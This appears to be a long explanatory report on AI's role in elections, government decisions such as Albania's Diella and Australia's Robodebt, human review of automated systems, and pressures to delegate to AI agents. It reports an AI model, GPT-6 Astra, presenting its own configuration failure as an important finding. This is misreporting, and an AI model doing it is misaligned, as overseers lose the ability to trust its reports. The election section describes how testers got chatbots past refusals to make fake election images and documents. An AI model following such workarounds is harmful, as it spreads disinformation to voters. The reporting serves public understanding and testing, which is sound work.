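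Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When it removed the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic concluded that both would still need substantial human direction. It reported these results in April, and newer models may need less direction.

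Independent tests were less reassuring. Toluse Olorunnipa called one set of results "ominous" in an October article in The Atlantic, which Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes. The article's examples match *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a study by Norden and six colleagues that the Brennan Center ran between February and August.

In the first part of the study, the researchers posed as people who believed common conspiracy theories, such as that voting machines are rigged. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. This surprised Norden, who had expected them to agree with the user. But half the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed election worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party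 observers are present.

The researchers then asked for fake evidence to support the same theories. Chatbots helped them work out how to make it convincing, but most refused to write a hundred prompts for producing it in bulk. Grok wrote the prompts, after noting that its rules didn't list election disinformation as forbidden. Image, video and audio tools then used them to produce scenes such as a man stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal raid on a voter registration drive.

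*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some refusals were easy to reverse. A slower, more deliberative version of ChatGPT wouldn't forge a Homeland Security memo but offered one labeled as fictional, and the faster version then removed the label. The video company Runway's tool made a scene of someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots. Gemini added them when the researchers uploaded the picture.

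Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. Only OpenAI had clearly improved, with ChatGPT now responding with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

Voters could not rely on chatbots to spot AI-generated images either. Most chatbots failed to recognise them, including some they had made themselves. A California law that took effect on 2 August requires large AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate, but Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for these labels. Norden named Gemini as the exception.

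The Brennan Center tested whether the tools would make fakes, not whether the fakes would reach or persuade anyone. A person gave the instructions at each stage. An agent with access to several tools could do the same work faster, and if one company's tool refused a request, the agent could try another company's, as the researchers did with Runway's picture.

### Who can get around the rules

A company can close a customer's account, but that only stops the customer from using that company's models. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The group planned to try again with an open-source alternative, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own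 computers, where its developer can't monitor the conversations or withdraw access. Users can often also train the model to stop refusing requests.

Foreign operators can avoid prosecution by staying abroad, and they have several AI companies to choose from. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which suggests those operations didn't depend on ChatGPT for planning.

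AI systems can also spread a fake that they weren't used to make. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. A voter who asked one of those tools about the story could have mistaken the answer for independent confirmation.

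A network of fake accounts can post heavily without any one account looking unusually active. For example, 1,000 accounts that each post five messages a day produce 5,000 messages. Agents can give each account its own history and style, so platforms can't rely on finding copied text, but they can still look for accounts that share internet addresses or payment details, or that become active together.

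Other safeguards apply even when an operator has escaped every AI company's rules. A message needs a phone company, a platform or a publisher to reach voters, and a donation needs a payment. Banks normally identify cardholders, so 1,000 invented donors would need 1,000 working means of payment, and using stolen cards or borrowed names is already a crime. This makes donations much harder to fake than opinions. The checks on publishing are weaker. Ahmed reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories with smaller outlets around the world, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, before OpenAI stopped them.

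Existing law can also punish people for what they do with AI, though not reliably. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice urged voters to "save your vote" for the general election. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). PolitiFact reports that the political consultant who commissioned the audio faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

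In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant, Steve Kramer, after the defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party hadn't approved it. The FCC's fine was separate from the criminal case. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' identities more strictly.

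## Which government decisions have been handed to AI systems?

Governments have mostly given AI systems the work that comes before a decision, such as sorting applications, flagging suspicious cases and drafting text. Albania's AI "minister" doesn't appear to have awarded any public contracts, while much simpler software in Australia issued unlawful debts to hundreds of thousands of people. The law usually requires an official to make or answer for the decision, but in several systems officials almost never overruled the software.

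### Albania's virtual minister

Diella ("sun" in Albanian) began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. It guided people to the right service and helped them get official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. AKSHI later gave it a voice and an avatar in traditional dress, based on the actor Anila Bisha.

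On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella to his new cabinet. He promised that it would decide all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them "100% corruption-free", The Journal reported. That would have put Diella at step three of the scale in the first section, choosing who received public money under rules that people had set.

Rama kept the formal authority. The president's decree made him directly responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A week later, Rama showed parliament a video of Diella giving a speech, and opposition protests ended the session after 25 minutes.

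Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still a chatbot five months after its appointment. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. Bisha was suing for €1 million, saying she had lent her face and voice only to the portal's assistant, and only for one year. The government said her claim had no basis.

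By then prosecutors were investigating AKSHI's own tenders. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest and other measures for senior officials at the agency. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that, as of August, prosecutors had accused officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The tender for Diella's development was not among the suspect ones.

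Even so, the case weakens the argument that software can't be bribed. The people who run a system like Diella can change its instructions, choose which documents it reads or alter its scores afterwards, so a company might bribe them instead of the officials who used to compare bids.

### Has Diella decided any tender?

There is no public evidence that it has. In a speech in November 2026, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system and that Diella was being prepared for it. Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect the documents themselves. It would also oversee the technical specifications, the maximum price and the evaluation of bids. But in its introduction to the speech,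 the government promises that humans will still make the decisions, which lowers the plan from step three to step one or two.

The starting date is unclear. On 7 October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj expected procurement to start using AI that autumn. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives her target as autumn of the following year. The later date fits better, because nobody had begun to build the system as of November.

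Public bodies still run the tenders. In August a state-owned health operator invited bids for a $45 million contract to provide kidney dialysis in five cities. Only one company bid, and the operator declared it the winner on 10 September. The tender was cancelled within days over "significant errors or shortcomings in the tender documents", according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania Cancels $45 Million Hemodialysis Tender After Sole Bidder Was Declared Winner* (2026). An AI system that only compared bids would have had nothing to compare, but one that checked the documents before publication might have helped if the officials who wrote them had acted on its warnings. Rama said in his speech that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU, so bid comparison would have the same limit well beyond Albania.

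Diella has kept its title, partly because the title carries no power. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that concerned Diella, and a majority of the court refused on 8 October 2026. The court reasoned that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the decrees had not created a new ministry. The government won the case, but the court's reasoning would make it hard to defend a contract that Diella had awarded by itself.

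Diella has improved more as a chatbot than as a minister. With version 4.0, released around the start of November, users can ask for a document in ordinary language, and Diella opens the right service and helps with the steps to prepare it. In a video message in Diella's name, the government claimed more than 3 million interactions and help with over 160,000 documents since January 2025, based on its own figures, according to JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second procurement assistant, Gjoni, is due soon.

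### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage without using AI. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was used to find benefit recipients who had earned more than they declared. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

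A hypothetical worker has no job for the first half of the year and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds work and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000. The software averages this over the year's 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each, including those when she correctly reported no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the software calculates that she was overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed it. She gets a demand for $5,200, although she owes nothing.

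Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers. Robodebt made recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. At its peak, it started about 20,000 reviews a week, as many as the welfare department had previously carried out in a year.

The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million before courts and lawyers forced it to stop. It repaid the money, settled a class action for A$112 million and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel". The commission had heard from the families of people who killed themselves after receiving demands.

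The designers' mistake was to treat an average as proof of a debt, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful. The arithmetic itself worked as they intended. The software repeated the mistake for everyone whose income varied during the year, whereas an official making it by hand would have harmed only the people in her own caseload.

### Visas, contracts and medical care

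More recent systems usually leave the final decision to a person, but they affect which cases get attention. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. In simple cases, the software can confirm that an applicant meets the main requirements, and an officer then carries out security checks. Only an officer can refuse a visa, though officers may be more suspicious of applications that the software didn't pass.

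The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. Amnesty International found that the staff got no explanation of why the model had given someone a high score, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what it might be. The wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of parents, brought down the government in January 2021.

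AI systems with no official title have also influenced government contracts. In 2025 an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The department said its staff had reviewed the cancellations, so the tool was at step one, but its output determined which contracts the staff looked at first.

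In January 2026, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help judge requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must approve any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to want the clinician to approve refusals quickly.

AI agents have entered government offices mainly as assistants. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration made agents available to all its staff for multi-step work, such as reviewing applications and planning inspections. Their use is optional. The US tax service has introduced agents in some of its offices, including the one that handles appeals, to search and summarise case files. An agent that summarises an appeal does not decide it, but the official may never consider the taxpayer's best argument if the summary leaves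 it out.

### Writing and cutting rules

A single rule can affect more people than thousands of individual decisions. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, including safety rules. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough." He expected a first draft to take no more than 20 minutes.

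A safety rule for aircraft or pipelines depends on engineering evidence, and a fluent draft can hide that nobody has checked the evidence. A department could use the time it saves on drafting to check it, but has less reason to do so if it also wants to publish rules faster.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and hoped to eliminate half of them. At the housing department, the tool had helped make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said it had made several errors, such as concluding that a rule departed from the law when the rule's wording was correct.

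To repeal a regulation that a tool has flagged, a US agency generally still has to publish the proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its choice, whether a person or an AI system wrote the draft. A court can cancel the repeal if the explanation is poor. But these requirements would catch a mistake about the law only if someone had the time and money to challenge it, which is much less likely for an obscure rule among 100,000 than for a well-known one.

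Legislators have also used AI, sometimes without disclosing it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. The law was still valid because his colleagues had read the text and voted on it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates went further, with plans for an AI system that would track the effects of laws and suggest changes to them. Such a system could influence which laws are changed, before drafting begins.

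### Comments from people who may not exist

US agencies must invite the public to comment on most proposed regulations, and AI makes it easy to send them thousands of different comments. Fake comments predate language models. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using ordinary software. Many of the fakes repeated the same phrases, which made them easier to find.

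Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health coverage in Idaho. These were more than half of the comments the government received. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew his comments.

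A campaign in southern California shows how this might work outside an experiment. In 2025 the region's air-quality agency considered rules to phase out gas-powered heaters and received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help people write to officials. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The Los Angeles Times later reported that when agency staff contacted a small sample of the senders, some said they hadn't written the comments. The comments may not have changed the result, because the industry also lobbied the board in other ways.

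A US federal agency has to answer significant objections rather than count supporters, so it can answer 20,000 versions of one complaint once. But someone must first read the comments to find out that they are the same. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of one employee's time. The agency would have a harder problem if an AI agent wrote 500 detailed objections, each with its own technical claim, because it might have to answer all of them or risk losing in court.

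Agencies can use AI to read the comments too. The British government's tool Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and the government reported that its first live results closely matched those of officials. Sorting by theme suits opinions that many people share, but it risks missing a single engineer's warning, which may fit no theme even if it is the most important comment.

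### What the law requires of an official decision

A public power belongs to the office named in law, which can delegate it only as far as the law allows. Some countries let computers exercise such powers within limits. German law permits a fully automated official decision if a legal provision authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. A routine tax assessment can meet that test, but a choice between two bids that differ in quality as well as price usually would not.

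Without such a provision, a computer's output may not count as a decision at all. In 2018 an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter in which the tax office seemed to tell a man that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid the sum, and the office later asked for more interest. Two of the three judges ruled for the office because no official had reached the decision in the letter. The rule that protects people from unauthorised software therefore left him unable to rely on the letter.

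EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A national law can authorise exceptions if it includes safeguards. The rule can still apply when an official signs the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if a benefits office scored Ana, the saver from earlier sections, and an official nearly always followed the score. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, described in the previous section, will add requirements for some of these systems.

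Officials often also have to give reasons, so that people know what to challenge. Ana learns very little from a score of 38 out of 100, but if she is told that her brother's income was counted although he moved out in March, she can send proof of his new address. In 2017 a US federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim against their school district because they had no way to check the secret formula behind scores that could be used to fire them. Language models can make it harder to know what to challenge, since a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its recommendation.

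Appeals correct individual mistakes more reliably than they fix faulty systems. Australian tribunal members ruled against Robodebt debts from 2017 onwards. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and demands for repayment continued for everyone else until a test case in 2019. Appeals also require people to know that a decision is wrong and be able to contest it, which is hardest for many of those who depend on benefits.

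### When the signature becomes routine

These protections assume that the official who signs has made a real choice. The available counts suggest that many don't:

| System | What officials could do | How often they changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Poland: sorting unemployed people by the help they would get | Choose a different category | 0.58% of cases |
| Catalonia: estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend | Change the risk level | 3.2% |
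| Spain: estimating the danger to victims of domestic violence | Raise the risk level | About 5% |

The Polish figure comes from the digital-rights group Panoptykon, which found that staff had little time for each case. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

The share of results that officials change limits how many of the system's mistakes they could have corrected. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. If officials change 0.58% of the results, they change 58, so at least 442 cases are still decided wrongly even if every change is right. A low rate doesn't prove that officials are careless, though, because they should rarely overrule a system that is rarely wrong.

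People don't always follow an algorithm's advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer's risk score for each family. A fault made some of the scores wrong for a time, and Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with the family's records. Judges in Kentucky often departed from recommendations about which defendants to release before trial, even after a 2011 law required them to consider a risk assessment. In experiments that included Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's.

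Officials' deference to AI systems probably depends on their working conditions at least as much as on any natural trust in computers. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International describe a British immigration tool that prompts officials for a written explanation if they reject its recommendation but not if they accept it. Accepting is therefore quicker, which gives officials with heavy caseloads a reason to do it. In an extreme example from the private sector, ProPublica found that over two months in 2022, doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed refusals prepared by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

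Senior officials can also miss errors made by AI. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and each later told the Senate that someone on their staff had used an AI tool to help draft the ruling. The judges had full legal power to decide and every reason to read carefully, but they didn't catch the errors. The parties' lawyers did because they knew the cases, but most people who receive a benefits decision have no lawyer to do this.

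An agency could measure the problem by mixing cases with known errors into its officials' normal work and counting how many they catch. If they caught 10 out of 100, the agency would know that an official's signature offered little protection, even if its rules required human control. It could also have officials judge a sample of cases before they see the system's recommendation. Both checks take staff time, and agencies often buy these systems to save staff time.

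## What pushes institutions to give AI agents more control, and what holds them back?

Institutions give AI agents more control mainly because having a person check each decision is slow and expensive, and because rivals may stop checking before they do. AI companies have delegated fastest. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026. Other institutions hold back because agents still make serious mistakes, the agents' owners are accountable for them, and much of the public doesn't want AI to make final decisions about people.

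### Rivals who don't wait for approval

If two firms use similar agents and only one requires a person to approve each action, the other can act sooner and employ fewer people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such firms will hand over more and more decisions, even if no manager wants to give up authority, because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but stock trading provides a real example from before AI agents.

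Checking an order takes a little time, and in high-speed trading a rival can use that time to get the better price. In the 2000s some brokers therefore let their fastest customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchanges, a practice known as naked access. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that it made up 38% of US share trading in 2009. A broker that insisted on checks risked losing those customers. The SEC's market access rule then required checks from every broker, so brokers no longer lost business to competitors that skipped them.

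Election campaigns face a weaker version of this pressure. Suppose 2,000 voters a day reply to a campaign's texts. Approving each answer for a minute would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day, while a rival's agent answers everyone within 30 seconds. This kind of reach won over even Ace Parsi, who dislikes AI. But if fast answers win very few votes, as the evidence suggests, a campaign whose staff approve each answer loses little. Its managers may still copy the rival because they can't see how little the rival has gained.

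Competition also favours caution when agents decide badly. An investor who refused most of the trades that agents proposed on the DXAP platform would probably have kept more of her money than one who allowed them all.

### One reviewer and 28,800 decisions

Suppose a company runs 100 agents day and night, and each makes a decision every five minutes, about the pace of the agents on DX Terminal Pro. Together, they would make 28,800 decisions a day. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each decision can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 180 reviewers to check every decision.

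If each check takes three minutes and reviewers earn $30 an hour, a check costs $1.50, and 28,800 checks a day cost $43,200. The checks are worth the money only if they prevent an average loss of more than $1.50 per decision, which is plausible for $50,000 transfers but not for $50 grocery orders. Checking also delays each decision by at least three minutes, and a share price may move in that time.

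The company could manage with fewer reviewers if many of the decisions were to do nothing, as they often are in trading. If 90% were, only 2,880 would need approval, which is work for 18 people. It could also check only some of the decisions:

| What people check | Checks per day | Reviewers needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 28,800 | 180 | Tired reviewers approve without reading |
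| A random 2% | 576 | 4 | Any single disastrous decision has a 98% chance of going unchecked |
| Decisions worth over $500, if these are 1% of the total | 288 | 2 | Small losses add up |

Random checks are good at catching repeated faults. If an agent makes the same mistake in all 288 of its decisions in a day, the chance that a 2% sample misses every one is about 0.3%. But if reviewers check decisions afterwards, the agent may repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices.

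The $500 limit leaves 28,512 decisions a day unchecked. If each one lost $500, the company would lose more than $14 million a day. A second limit of $2,000 a day for each agent would reduce the worst case to $200,000, plus whatever the reviewers wrongly approved. It would also stop an agent from avoiding review by splitting a $5,000 purchase into ten smaller ones.

These limits move most of the agents' work from step two to step three of the scale in the first section. The arithmetic supports the view of Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that having a human in the loop for every action is unrealistic.

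A company could instead have a second AI system check the first. That would cost less, but the two systems may share weaknesses, as the agents in Anthropic's office shop did.

Human review also makes up a growing share of the cost as AI gets cheaper. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. If a decision costs $1 in computing and $1.50 in review, a 40-fold fall cuts the computing cost to 2.5 cents. Review then makes up 98% of the total, so a manager who wants to save money has almost nothing else to cut. However, companies often spend the savings on newer, more expensive models, and running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop still cost far more than it made in sales.

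### When is an agent good enough?

A manager gains little by removing a reviewer who has to correct most of an agent's work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it sets for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised work of that quality from a person.

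In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

But Epoch dropped one simple task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An agent can therefore improve a lot without getting more authority, then take over a task after one more small improvement. The newest models haven't reached that point on the remaining tasks. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

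METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models start to fail at it. In its original chart this length doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

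Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics. Institutions can also trust an agent sooner if they can check its results. A company can confirm within minutes that an agent has matched invoices to payments, but a ministry might need years to learn whether an agent chose a good housing policy.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that by the end of 2027 a company will probably be able to replace its human AI researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

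Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. The surprise is a reason both to expect faster progress and to distrust the model, and the forecasters haven't settled why it was wrong.

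Other evidence suggests a longer wait. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long in estimates extrapolated from METR's chart as in OpenAI's internal figures, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In an earlier test, AI failed to do the job of Epoch researcher Anson Ho, but he expected it to manage at least some of his tasks by the end of the decade.

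Even if the fast forecast is right, banks and ministries could take much longer to delegate work to AI agents. Delegation becomes more rewarding as agents become more capable, but someone still has to give an agent a password, a budget or a place in an official procedure.

### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have fewer such obstacles. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September and was speeding up development of the next model. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

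Writing code and leading research involve different amounts of control. If an engineer chooses what to build and can reject Claude's code, Claude stays at step two. When Claude leads research under supervision, it may be closer to step three. The 26% figure is also uncertain because Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led.

METR's assessment is more independent, since outsiders made it with unusual access to the company. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace was plausible and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible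 interpretations.

Nearly every pressure to delegate is strong at these companies. They compete closely, their engineers know the tools well, and automatic tests catch many coding errors before customers see them. If a change fails, an engineer can usually restore the earlier version. A benefits office has no automatic test for a fair decision and no rival office that will take its claimants, so its managers can move more slowly. We can therefore infer little from Anthropic's figures about how soon a government will let agents decide claims.

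### Industry money and state laws

AI companies and their investors also try to shape the rules that limit delegation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court.

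Supporters of a single national framework argue that 50 different sets of rules would hurt start-ups most, because large companies can afford more lawyers, and would help China catch up. There is also a case for waiting to regulate, because a legislature that acts early may ban harmless uses and miss the ones that later cause trouble. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the public demands. But responding late can also do harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before the government stopped it.

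AI companies are divided over regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for government regulation, and that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and some state laws. OpenAI's president helps fund a political network that is more hostile to state rules than the company is.

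Depending on its wording, a federal law that overrode state rules could remove state limits on what agents do, such as California's ban on bots that mislead voters about being artificial. Businesses and campaigns would then have one less reason to limit what their agents do. Such a law wouldn't by itself give agents new powers, and much of the fight has been over safety duties for developers rather than how much authority an agent may have.

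### Lawsuits, insurance and lost customers

Liability does most to limit the control given to AI agents when the person who sets the limits also pays for mistakes. A shop owner who may have to cover an agent's bad purchases has a reason to cap its spending. The agent's developer often has less reason to worry, because under current rules much of the loss falls on the user. The developer can also earn more if customers let the agent do more.

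Insurance can either discourage or encourage giving agents more control. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI. A business whose insurer uses them may have to pay for an agent's mistakes itself, which is a reason to keep a person in charge. But an insurer could agree to cover an agent that has a spending cap and keeps good records, which would encourage businesses to delegate more within safer limits. Insurers have particular reason to be careful with popular models, since one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

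Under professional rules, a lawyer or doctor who relies carelessly on AI can lose the right to practise, and insurance can't easily remove that penalty. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI but must check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. On paper, this keeps AI at step one or two for legal filings, but busy lawyers, like busy officials, can still sign drafts without checking them carefully.

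Poor results can also make a company take work back from AI. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. It could do this because people with the right skills were still available, which may not always be the case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that many small replacements could together weaken people's influence over society.

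### Which decisions would people let AI make?

Americans appear more willing to let AI help with a decision than to let it decide. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and only 7% supported it. By comparison, 41% opposed using AI to review job applications.

Public support for using AI also depends on the task. In a 2025 Pew survey, 74% of Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather and 70% in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. The support for fraud detection is notable because governments have already harmed many people with faulty software for that purpose. But "at least a small role" could mean flagging a suspicious claim for an official, so the result doesn't show that people would let AI stop someone's payments.

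These surveys were about AI in general, and the one on hiring took place before most people had used a chatbot. Much recent polling is about other complaints, such as data centres, and people who oppose those may still be happy to have an agent book a flight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier that year in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs.

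Public distrust can stop an institution from delegating to AI agents, but it can also lead the institution to hide what it has delegated, as some campaigns that use AI agents to text voters do. Voters can punish a campaign for using an agent only if they find out about it.

### The November dispute over superintelligent AI

In late November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. The dispute began with an Axios report on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems.

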